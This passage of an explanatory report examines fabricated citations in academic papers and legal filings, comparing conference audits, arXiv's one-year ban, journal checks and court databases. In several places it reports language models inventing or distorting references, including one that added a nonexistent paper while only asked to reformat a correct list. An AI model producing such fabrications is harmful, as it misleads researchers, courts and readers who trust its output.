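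Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that his company's software flags about ten times as many citations in submitted manuscripts as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch many of them. This account is more favourable to journals than the bioRxiv comparison, but both could be true. The comparison includes only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it leaves out fabrications that never reached print because a journal rejected the whole paper.

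### Why audits of the same conference disagree

Several teams have audited papers from computer science conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 fabricated citations, which Ansari later classified. For *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their program RefChecker on papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML and the security conference USENIX Security. *GhostCite* covers eight AI and security conferences, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers three computational linguistics conferences, and *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) covers research on computing education.

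| Audit | Papers | What counts | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Errors typical of AI, such as invented authors or blended titles | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | About 5% with two or more |
| *GhostCite* | 56,381 from eight venues, 2020–2025 | No work with a closely matching title | 0.89% in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
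| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | No such work, or at least two key details wrong | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | No such work, and details that are provably false | 2.3% |

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a fabricated citation. Denny and colleagues give the example of a real paper cited with two of its six authors missing. They would not count the citation as fabricated, because its other details are correct and a reader can find the paper. *GhostCite* would accept it because the title is right. Russinovich and colleagues might count it as fabricated, depending on what they consider a substantial mismatch. GPTZero's definition of fabrication includes dropping authors, but its table of examples classifies a citation with one missing author as merely flawed.

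The audits also differ in how far they searched and how they checked the results. GPTZero's count for NeurIPS 2025 is a minimum. The company says it found hundreds of fabricated citations, but it published only 100, from 53 papers (its page also says 51 papers). People confirmed that each of the 100 was fabricated.

Russinovich and colleagues describe their findings as "likely" fabrications. Their result depends on a very low false positive rate. A checker that wrongly flags 0.7 percent of genuine references at random would produce two or more false flags in about one in twenty papers with 50 genuine references each. RefChecker, presumably the same program, flagged 36 of 71 genuine references in the GESIS comparison of free tools. The conference audit added a web search for unresolved references, which should have removed many false flags, but its 5 percent figure is still less reliable than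 GPTZero's 1.1 percent.

GPTZero has a commercial reason to find fabrications because it sells the checker that found them and advertises it on the page that lists them. The company says the tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations, but Shi and colleagues measured a detection rate of 72.4 percent. The list is more trustworthy than the advertising because it names the papers, and anyone can look up the citations. One team whose paper was listed replied that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference, and supplied the real one, which had a different title and mostly different authors.

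Sakai and colleagues searched more narrowly. They considered only references that mentioned arXiv or a computational linguistics venue, and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one fabrication. Their count of 275 affected papers in 2025 is therefore also a minimum.

*GhostCite* shows why a count of papers with invalid citations needs a baseline. Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76 and 0.98 percent of papers had an invalid citation. At the average rate for those years, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had one. The researchers found about 235, so the increase accounts for fewer than half of the affected papers. The older cases include human errors, such as a half-remembered title.

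Checking flagged citations by hand takes a lot of work. *GhostCite*'s software flagged 2,530 citations, and a team of 16 spent about a month reviewing them and found that only 739 were invalid. Sakai and colleagues checked 2,950 suspicious papers and found a fabrication in 295. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors looked wrong. The largest group, 229 references, were correct in the PDF and wrong only in the publisher's database.

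### How 17.0 percent became 0.14 percent

One audit greatly overstated the rate of untraceable citations because it relied on software for this step. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models did not lead to any source. A reader then asked how that figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors. İlter re-examined the same papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), withdrawing the claim in November and correcting the rate to 0.14 percent.

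The main problem was reading references from PDFs. Extracting text from a PDF often removes spaces, so an article's DOI can run into the words after it. İlter's software looked up the whole string, found nothing and recorded the DOI as invented. Of the 154 citations it labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text on the end of the DOI and 33 had a DOI that was cut short. The software also treated fragments of tables and captions as references. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which together contained a third of all the references.

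For the second version, İlter read the bibliographies from the LaTeX files, the source text for the papers' PDFs. This recovered 9,281 references instead of 5,514. A new rule separated sources that a completed search did not find from those whose searches did not finish. İlter then reviewed 326 doubtful references with help from the AI model Claude.

The first version had labelled 939 citations as phantoms. İlter traced each one:

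| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| No corresponding reference in the source files | 208 |
| Real works with faulty details, non-academic sources, or not checked | 42 |
| Reviewed by hand, none fabricated | 37 |

The second version found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 it could check. The first version had missed all 13, so its precision and detection rate were both zero. Nine were in papers from which it had extracted nothing, and the other four were in one paper, which it had processed without flagging any of them.

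Nine of the 13 are chimeric references, and İlter could not trace the other four to any publication. One of the nine cites a real system called REPE but credits it to Zhang, Chen and Zhao at the EMNLP conference. The actual paper is by Zhu and five others, has a different title, and appeared at ACL. Another cites a 2022 paper by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues under the wrong title and lists the journal as *Patterns* instead of *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It also misnames his co-authors Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen as Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen.

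Two chimeric references include the correct arXiv identifier for the paper they misrepresent, so looking up the identifier seems to confirm them. One cites Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues, with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title.

These references were hard for software to catch, even with clean text. The first automatic pass put 49 references in the categories most likely to contain fabrications, but only five were fabricated. The other eight fabrications looked like real papers with slightly different titles. İlter then compared authors, which should expose a chimeric reference, but this flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. Five had titles so altered that the search never found the real paper, so the software had no authors to compare. The other two passed as real papers with variant titles.

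The corrected figure has weaknesses too. Nobody independently checked İlter's verdicts, and 280 of the 326 were based on the records the software had found and general knowledge of the literature, without a separate search. The stated margin of error, 0.08 to 0.25 percent, was calculated as if the references were independent, but 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers. So a different set of 50 surveys could easily give a rate outside that range.

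A rate per reference can also understate the problem for readers. The surveys averaged 186 references each, and 4 of the 50 (8 percent) contained at least one fabrication, a higher share than in any of the conference audits.

İlter's mistake also shows the main strength of the excess method. If İlter had run the original software on surveys from 2020, it would probably have found a similar share of phantoms, ruling out language models as the cause.

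### Thinly spread or concentrated in a few papers

The audits seem to disagree about whether a few bad papers are responsible for the fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* concludes that they are not. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10 percent) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In the *Lancet* audit, 91 percent of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and nearly nine in ten of those in *GhostCite* had a single invalid one. İlter, by contrast, concludes that fabrications cluster within papers.

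Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The worst paper in İlter's audit had 7 fabrications among 336 references, and the next worst had 4 among 194. Both rates are about 2 percent, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* would class both papers as lightly affected and treat them as evidence that fabrication is widespread.

In the *Lancet* data, fabricated citations cluster far more than chance would produce, but most are still in papers with only one or two. If the 4,046 fabrications had been spread at random across the 2.47 million papers, the expected number of papers with three or more would be far below one. The researchers found 246. These make up 9 percent of the affected papers and contain between 18 and 37 percent of the fabrications. The share is 18 percent if each of them has exactly three, and 37 percent if each of the other 2,564 affected papers has only one.

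Some papers contain far more fabricated references than most. A 2025 article on urinary surgery had 18 fabricated references among the 30 that Topaz's team checked. One NeurIPS paper accounts for 13 of the 100 citations in GPTZero's list. Topaz's team also found 15 fabricated references across 11 papers that shared two core authors and appeared in the same surgical journal. The team saw this as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts or authorship.

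A reviewer who looks up 5 of the 30 references in the urinary surgery article has a 99 percent chance of finding a fabrication. In a more typical paper, with one fabrication among 40 references, checking 5 gives only a 1 in 8 chance of finding it.

Software flags are more informative when a paper has several of them. Sakai and colleagues used a program that relied on simple title matching. When it flagged one reference in a paper, the paper contained a confirmed fabrication 5 percent of the time. The share was 41 percent with three flags and 61 percent with four, and all ten papers with nine or more flags contained a confirmed fabrication. An editor with little time could start with papers that have several flags, but should expect to miss many papers with fabrications, because two-thirds of those in the audit had only one or two flags.

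Authorship is a weaker clue. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that fabrication was more common in papers with few authors and in papers whose last author, often the senior one, had published little before 2023. Most such authors have presumably fabricated nothing, so this is at best a reason to check a few more references.

### What caused the fabrications

A fabricated reference rarely shows how it got into a paper, but occasionally an author explains. Naddaf and Quill describe a dentistry paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. One of its authors said that a language model had suggested the citation and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal replaced the citation with one to a preprint that Cabanac had written.

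Even when a language model produced a false citation, the author may have started with a real source. In a statement quoted in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), NeurIPS suggested that authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference. An author who did this may have read the paper, while one who asked for "some relevant citations" probably had not, but the resulting citations could look the same.

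Other errors come from databases. *GhostCite* found the same wrong title for a well-known paper, *AugMix*, in 16 separate papers. The researchers traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that many conferences use for peer review. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on attacking language models, supposedly from ACL 2024. At least two papers cite it. A language model may have invented the entry, but later authors could have copied it without using AI.

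The timing of the increase suggests that language models contributed, but doesn't prove it. Topaz's team notes that language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. The team considers this consistent with the steep rise in 2024, but says paper mills and changes in which journals PubMed indexes may also have contributed. In İlter's audit, one survey lists the same two invented co-authors on two different references, and another credits real systems to pairs such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". Independent human slips are unlikely to explain these errors. A language model is the most plausible alternative, though this is unproven.

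The audits also count every fabricated reference equally. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, criticised the *Lancet* audit for this when he spoke to Retraction Watch. Inventing a study in a review article could change the conclusion, because the cited studies are effectively the data, while a fabricated reference in the opening paragraph of an experimental paper may have no effect on the paper's conclusion.

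None of these audits tested whether real sources support the claims attached to them. Hosseini considers inaccurate and biased AI citations a bigger problem than invented ones, and *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also suggests that misrepresented sources are more common than invented ones. The older figure of 25.4 percent for quotation errors in medical papers is nearly a hundred times the excess of unmatched references in PubMed Central, but it predates chatbots, so it cannot show whether chatbots have made misrepresentation more common. Researchers would have to run the same support check on papers from before and after 2022 to find out.

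## What happened when venues screened submissions

Conferences, preprint servers and publishers can look up a paper's references before publication, while they can still reject it. Several did so in 2025 and 2026. The software they used was quick, but people had to confirm what it flagged.

### ICLR's checks at submission

The machine-learning conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. At first its program chairs, who run the selection, relied on area chairs to spot fabricated references. Each area chair oversees the reviews of a batch of papers. ICLR announced that it would use software for detecting AI-written text to help choose which papers the area chairs examined, but would act only if the area chairs found concrete evidence.

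The program chairs then added a reference check. According to ICLR, software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. Area chairs reviewed the flagged references first, and the program chairs then checked them all again, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The program chairs desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fabrication and let authors appeal.

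The chairs needed these extra readers because the software had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers with non-English titles that the authors had translated into English. A database that holds only the original title will not match the translation, but a person can usually find the paper through its authors and journal.

GPTZero's chief technology officer told Naddaf and Quill that the company had screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000. According to the program chairs, about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. So the software flagged about 1.3 percent of the citations, in about 5 percent of the papers. If each check took five minutes, one person would need 750 hours to check every flag, and three people who each checked every flag would need 2,250 hours in total. Checking all 700,000 citations once by hand would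 take about 58,000 hours.

During the review period, ICLR promised to report on the rejected papers "in a transparent manner", but the chairs later declined to say how many they had rejected for fabricated references. The conference desk-rejected 779 papers for violations of all kinds. Even if all 779 had fabricated references, more than 200 of the roughly 1,000 flagged manuscripts were not desk-rejected, because people cleared them or the authors withdrew them. ICLR also gave no figures for successful appeals or for fabrications that the software missed, so outsiders cannot calculate the precision or the detection rate.

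### ACL's check of accepted papers

ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, ran its software much later, at the final check of accepted papers. Reviewers had already spotted many nonexistent references during peer review, and those submissions were rejected. In the final check, software flagged possible problems, and program chairs and senior area chairs confirmed that more than 100 other papers cited nonexistent work. The chairs said they could use an automated system at this point because the papers no longer had to be anonymous.

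The chairs rejected these papers too, although they knew that some authors might have made travel plans. ACL's executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so correcting the reference does not restore the acceptance. The chairs applied the rule whether a person or a model had produced the reference, so they did not have to work out where each one came from.

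Checking so late wasted the original reviews of more than 100 papers. But at ICLR's acceptance rate of 27.4 percent, checking at submission means screening nearly four times as many papers. ACL did not report how many flags were false alarms.

### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv relies on nearly 300 volunteer moderators, so it cannot easily assign three experts to each suspect paper. In May 2026 it announced a penalty to deter careless authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote that a submission would lead to a one-year ban if it contained "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked a language model's output. 404 Media lists his examples, which include fabricated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers. After the ban, authors would have to get papers accepted at a reputable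 peer-reviewed venue before posting them.

This standard requires proof that authors failed to check, but not that they meant to deceive. It is easier to meet when a different article appears at the cited volume and page than when a search finds nothing. A moderator has to document the problem and the section chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty, according to remarks by Dietterich that techyes reproduces. Authors can appeal.

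arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder system to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically for three papers. arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. When the author list runs to thousands, it leaves the main sanction to the collaboration, though it may still suspend the person who submitted the paper.

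The main objection is that arXiv cannot apply the rule evenly. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised it in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Thousands of arXiv papers a year may contain fabricated references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they punish only a few authors, others will have little reason to start checking their references.

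If 1 percent of arXiv's 42,000 monthly submissions contained a fabricated reference, there would be 420 cases a month, or fewer than two per moderator. But the chair of the computer science section, which handles about half of arXiv's papers according to Nature, would have to confirm about 210 cases a month, or ten every working day. Enforcement would also depend on which moderators happened to look up references. In the pre-ban data behind *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, nearly four-fifths of fabricated references got through moderation.

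The ban could still work if a few people cause much of the trouble. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Nature that he has "informal evidence" of this. Natalie Khalil, whose company Reviewer3 sells AI-assisted peer review, objected that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to accept their work.

arXiv does not seem to have published any count of bans. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a *Nature* report in October, wrote that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May over fabricated references, but gave no number.

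Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From October 1, arXiv limited each author to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time (Gault, 2026). Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This does not show that the cap failed, because even more papers might have arrived without it. But Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland pointed out that co-authors can get around the cap by taking turns to submit.

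Software might eventually take over some of the checking. arXiv is testing language models for moderation, but Dietterich said in October they were far from ready to deploy. Sigurðsson said the hard part is testing and deploying tools, because the tools soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt.

### Does one fabrication discredit the whole paper?

Dietterich justified the ban by arguing that when authors have clearly not checked a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper", because authors who skip such a simple check may be skipping others. The NeurIPS board took a different view after GPTZero audited the conference's 2025 papers. It said the content of papers with incorrect references was "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might only have asked a model to format a citation.

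Both positions have critics. Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, thinks arXiv is too harsh. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, he compares an AI-generated reference to a speeding offence that shouldn't bring "the death penalty".

The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* criticises NeurIPS for being too lenient about fabricated references. It argues that they are as serious as fabricated experimental results, because authors cite earlier work as evidence for their claims. The post concedes that some fabricated references are accidental. One researcher, rushing to meet a deadline, gave a model a complete and correct reference list and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper and listed the researcher as an author, and nobody noticed before submission. The post still opposes leniency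 because it thinks leniency tempts authors to keep taking such chances.

To test both positions with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 papers come from careless authors, who never check what a model writes, and one in ten of those papers contains a fabricated reference. The other 9,000 come from careful authors, who miss a fabricated reference in one of every 500 papers.

| | Careless authors | Careful authors |
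|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Papers with a fabricated reference | 100 | 18 |
| Share of papers with a serious error in the results (assumed) | 40% | 15% |

A confirmed fabrication raises the chance that the authors were careless from 10 percent to 85 percent (100 in 118), which supports Dietterich's suspicion. But if carelessness is the only link between fabricated references and errors, the chance of a serious error in the results rises only from 17.5 to 36 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the affected papers would then have no serious error in their results, as the NeurIPS board suggested might be the case.

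What a confirmed fabrication implies about a paper depends heavily on how often careful authors let one through, which nobody seems to have measured. If they do so in one paper out of 50, a confirmed fabrication means only a 36 percent chance that the authors were careless and a 24 percent chance of a serious error.

Errors also differ in how strongly they suggest carelessness. Tay, a librarian who tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus, reports that these tools almost never invent references but can pass on small errors from their indexes. A slightly wrong author list is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. A leftover instruction to fill in the real experimental numbers is much stronger evidence, and it casts doubt on the results directly. Naddaf and Quill report that Mohammad Hosseini and the bioethicist David Resnik propose treating nonexistent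 references as research misconduct when they directly support the findings, as they can in a review article.

A conference can justify rejecting a paper over a fabricated reference even if it doesn't believe the results are wrong, because a predictable penalty gives authors a reason to check their references. But based on these numbers, many of the rejected papers would be sound. For a single fabricated reference, rejection with a chance to resubmit, as at ACL, therefore seems easier to defend than a ban that also covers the author's other work.

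### Why detecting AI-written text is a different test

Some venues also run software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. This software does not look up references, so it can flag a model-written paper whose references are all real and miss a paper that a person wrote but whose bibliography a model corrupted.

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used such a detector to enforce a different rule. Its chairs required people to write the papers, with AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. They ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on passages of about 100 words and scored each paper by the share of passages classified as AI-generated. A score of 90 percent was enough for rejection, normally without appeal. A score of 50 percent was enough if the authors had denied using AI or had not declared it. NeurIPS (2026) reports that the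 chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4 percent. For another 123, the authors had to show that they had followed the rule by supplying a version history in which they developed the paper's substance before using AI.

The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1 percent. In their own comparison, none of 159 conference papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, scored 50 percent or more. This supports a low rate, but a rate of nearly 2 percent would still produce no false positives in a sample that size about one time in twenty. The test concerns who wrote the text, so a paper with perfect references could have failed it. The chairs did not report whether any of the 178 papers contained a fabricated citation.

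ICLR used text detection only to choose papers for closer reading, which is a more sensible way to look for fabrication. If a citation lookup fails, the author can produce the source, but an author can hardly refute a probability score. Text detection becomes less useful even for choosing papers as AI writing spreads, because flagging a large share of submissions does little to narrow the search. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share of sampled papers that scored at least 50 percent rose from 5.6 percent in 2025 to 43.7 percent in 2026.

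### Checks by journals

Journal publishers have started to check references at submission, but they have released few results. Frontiers told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags possible reference problems in around 5 percent of manuscripts. The problems include irrelevant and retracted sources as well as fabricated ones, and some flags are false alarms. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all the journals it owns with Grounded AI's software.

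Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fabricated references. She uses iThenticate, a plagiarism detector that compares submissions with published text. A real reference usually matches entries in other papers' bibliographies, so she looks for partial or unusual matches and checks those by hand. This method would probably miss a fabricated reference that other papers had already copied. The 25 percent rate is based on confirmed cases at one journal in one month, so it is a poor guide to other journals.

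The same fabricated reference can have very different consequences:

| Venue | What happens after a fabrication is confirmed |
|---|---|
| ICLR | Desk rejection, with an appeal |
| ACL | Loss of acceptance, then normal resubmission |
| arXiv | One-year ban, with an appeal |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejection, with no resubmission to the journal |
| Springer Nature | Withdrawal of the submission |
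| Sage; Taylor & Francis | Rejection, or revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |

Johnston's journal belongs to Taylor & Francis, so authors can face a stricter rule at one journal than its publisher requires.

### Screening in court

Courts have much less experience with automated screening. Stanford University and Los Angeles County have introduced AI tools that screen requests for default judgment, in which a creditor asks to win because the other side has not responded. The tools look for defects such as missing proof, not for invented cases. In their blog post, Liu and colleagues propose a similar tool to check citations at or before filing. Law clerks could then spend less time looking for fabrications and more time helping people without lawyers.

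Checking citations is harder to automate than checking a default judgment, because a citation checker needs a complete database of decisions, while much of the evidence for a default judgment is already in the file. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 flagged genuine cases because of gaps in CourtListener. If a court automatically refused every flagged filing, a self-represented litigant could miss a deadline because the software failed to find a real case. A warning before filing would be safer, because the litigant could correct the citation or supply a copy of the decision.

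## What court records show

Courts are more open than ICLR, which would not say how many papers it had rejected for fabricated references. Court orders usually name the person who filed a fabrication and often explain how it was discovered. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected these decisions in a public database since April 2025. The database had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). On October 10 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States.

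### What the database includes

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that somebody relied on material that AI had made up. An accusation from the other side is not normally enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions that left the question open. He does not try to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

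An entry in the database does not have to involve a fake case or a penalty. One entry records that Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a fable he had co-written with ChatGPT and attached to a filing. A Manchester case from May 2023 is included because a legal newspaper reported it, and Charlotin notes that there may have been no formal decision. Other entries record only a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database as it stood in October and found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers were marked as ending in a professional sanction.

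### Why a list of caught cases gives no rate

A fabrication reaches the database only if somebody catches it, the court writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. So

entries = F × c × w × r

where F is the number of filings with fabrications, c is the share that somebody catches, w is the share of those that a court discusses in writing and links to AI, and r is the share of those decisions that Charlotin finds. If 40 percent of bad filings got through all three steps, 400 entries would mean 1,000 bad filings. If only 1 percent did, the same 400 entries would mean 40,000. A rate would also require the total number of filings, including those that nobody ever challenged.

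Comparisons between groups are risky too, because the three shares differ from group to group. Charlotin told Robert that he covers American cases especially well, since court records are easier to get there. That two-thirds of the entries are American is therefore poor evidence that American lawyers are more careless than others. A lawyer who passes off a fabrication as a typing error may keep the court's decision from mentioning AI, and so stay out of the database.

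Opponents also differ in their ability to check citations. A solo lawyer who sues a large company usually faces a firm with full access to Westlaw or Lexis. When the company's own lawyers file a brief against a self-represented plaintiff, the plaintiff may have no practical way to check it. The database would then overrepresent plaintiffs' lawyers from small firms and underrepresent lawyers for large companies. This bias may not be large, but we can't rule it out from the database alone.

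The trend over time is just as hard to read. Charlotin's count for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The fall may be real, but the counts for the latest quarters are incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, so if that figure and the fourth-quarter count are equally up to date, at least 33 of the new entries were decisions from earlier quarters. Court decisions also lag behind filings, sometimes by more than half a year.

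Fabrications may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Fewer entries could therefore mean either that lawyers file fewer fabrications or that courts catch a smaller share.

### Who gets caught

Self-represented litigants account for most of the entries. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, downloaded the American part of Charlotin's database in October 2025, and Vaquill did the same a year later. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which he describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

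| Collection | Entries | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfefferkorn, US, October 2025 | 274 | 58% | 42% |
| Vaquill, US, October 2026 | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| Lee, UK, October 2026 | 100 | 64% | 18% |

The American share barely changed while the number of entries grew more than fivefold. Lee's categories are looser. He counts lawyers who represent themselves as self-represented, puts 18 percent of entries in a mixed or unclear group, and includes suspected and disputed cases. He warns that his figures do not show which group makes more errors. About three-fifths of his entries come from employment, immigration and other tribunals, where people often appear without a lawyer.

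Pfefferkorn was mainly interested in the lawyers. She read the orders in 114 American cases decided between June 2023 and October 2025 and looked up the size of each of the 129 firms and government offices involved.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

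The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant in 31 percent. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them and Westlaw's tools in six.

The list doesn't show that small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn has no figure for how many briefs they file. She describes the American legal profession as "dominated by small and solo practices", so they would probably make up a large part of the list even if every firm made errors at the same rate. Still, her explanation is plausible, since a lawyer who works alone has a heavy caseload and often nobody to read a draft before it goes to court.

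Well-resourced lawyers get caught too. Pfefferkorn's list includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court and that two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The *Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search.

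Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling. Another involved no fake citation, so checking citations would not have exposed the problem. A police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a transcript of interviews with a mother into a statement that would "make a judge or reader weep".

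### Who notices the fabrication

American courts rely on the two sides to expose each other's mistakes. If a citation looks false, the judge can issue an order to show cause, which requires whoever signed the filing to explain why the court should not impose a penalty.

It is unclear whether opponents or courts catch more fabrications. Charlotin's database has no field for who caught them, and Pfefferkorn counted cases exposed by either group together. Individual cases show that both can miss fabrications.

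Opponents caught the fabricated citations in *Mata* and in a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. In the appeal, the opposing lawyer found that six cases cited in the opening brief did not exist. The side that filed the brief called them citation or formatting errors, then cited more nonexistent cases, bringing the total to 23.

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer sued a Mississippi city over unpaid fees. The city's lawyers cited four nonexistent cases in two briefs, and the plaintiff's lawyers cited two in their reply. Neither side told the court about the other's fakes. Judge Sharion Aycock found them when she could not locate the cases. All four lawyers said they first learned from her order that their own briefs contained fabrications.

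Because of those six citations, Aycock held a hearing, cancelled the trial and wrote a 23-page order, which she issued in June 2026, seven months after the first bad brief. She removed all four lawyers from the case, so both clients had to find new ones. The lawyers' fines totaled $8,000, all payable to the court.

Honest parties also pay to look for fabrications. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and the opposing lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes five minutes to check that each case exists. Those checks cost the client $500. Reading all the cases, at half an hour each, would cost $3,000. If one brief in 100 contains a fabrication, opponents spend $50,000 on existence checks for each bad brief they find. A court can order the offender to repay the client who faced the bad brief, but the other 99 clients have paid for checks that found nothing.

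### Must a lawyer check the other side's citations?

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employment appeal in the California Court of Appeal, the plaintiff's lawyer filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from cases, 21 of which were fabricated. The court found the fabrications itself and ordered the lawyer to pay it $10,000.

The defendants asked for their lawyers' fees. The court refused, pointing out that they had not alerted it to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them from its own order. Its second reason was that they had never stated how much their fees were, so they might have lost the fees anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) concludes that spotting an opponent's fakes is now "a form of financial self-defense". That is a fair reading, but the defendants still received the ordinary costs of the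 appeal, and the court did not announce a general duty to check.

Other courts have more bluntly faulted lawyers for missing an opponent's fabricated citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes *Nuvola v. Wright*, in which a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked nonexistent cases cited by his opponent. The court wrote that lawyers must do "a basic cite-check" of the other side's authorities, but it did not penalise him. In March 2026, a California appeals court held that a man in a dispute over a pet dog had lost the right to complain about two fabricated cases because his lawyer had failed to object and repeated them in a proposed order.

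Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate is "somewhat of a slippery slope". The usual rules cover what a lawyer signs or tells the court, and these lawyers neither signed the filings with fabricated citations nor presented them to the court. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, replied that lawyers already owe it to their clients to read the cases an opponent relies on, and that if they did, they would notice when a case doesn't exist.

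Dawson is right about the cases that an argument depends on. Making a client pay for a full reading of every case in the other side's brief is harder to justify. A duty to look up each case would be a reasonable compromise. Looking them up would have caught all six fakes in *Withers* but only a few of the problems in *Noland*, where most of the cited cases were real.

### Real cases with invented contents

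A lookup would have caught even less in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from a federal court in North Carolina. Derence Fivehouse, representing himself, had sued over a change in the medication that a military health programme covers. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer, filed a brief that cited real appeals court decisions for things they did not contain. It attributed the phrases "mere allegations" and "must have considered" to a decision that uses neither, and cited page 296 of another that ends on page 295.

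Fivehouse noticed and told the court, which confirmed that he was right. He was representing himself, but FindLaw reports that he was a retired Air Force colonel and a longtime military lawyer. Most people without a lawyer would find it much harder to challenge a government brief full of real case names.

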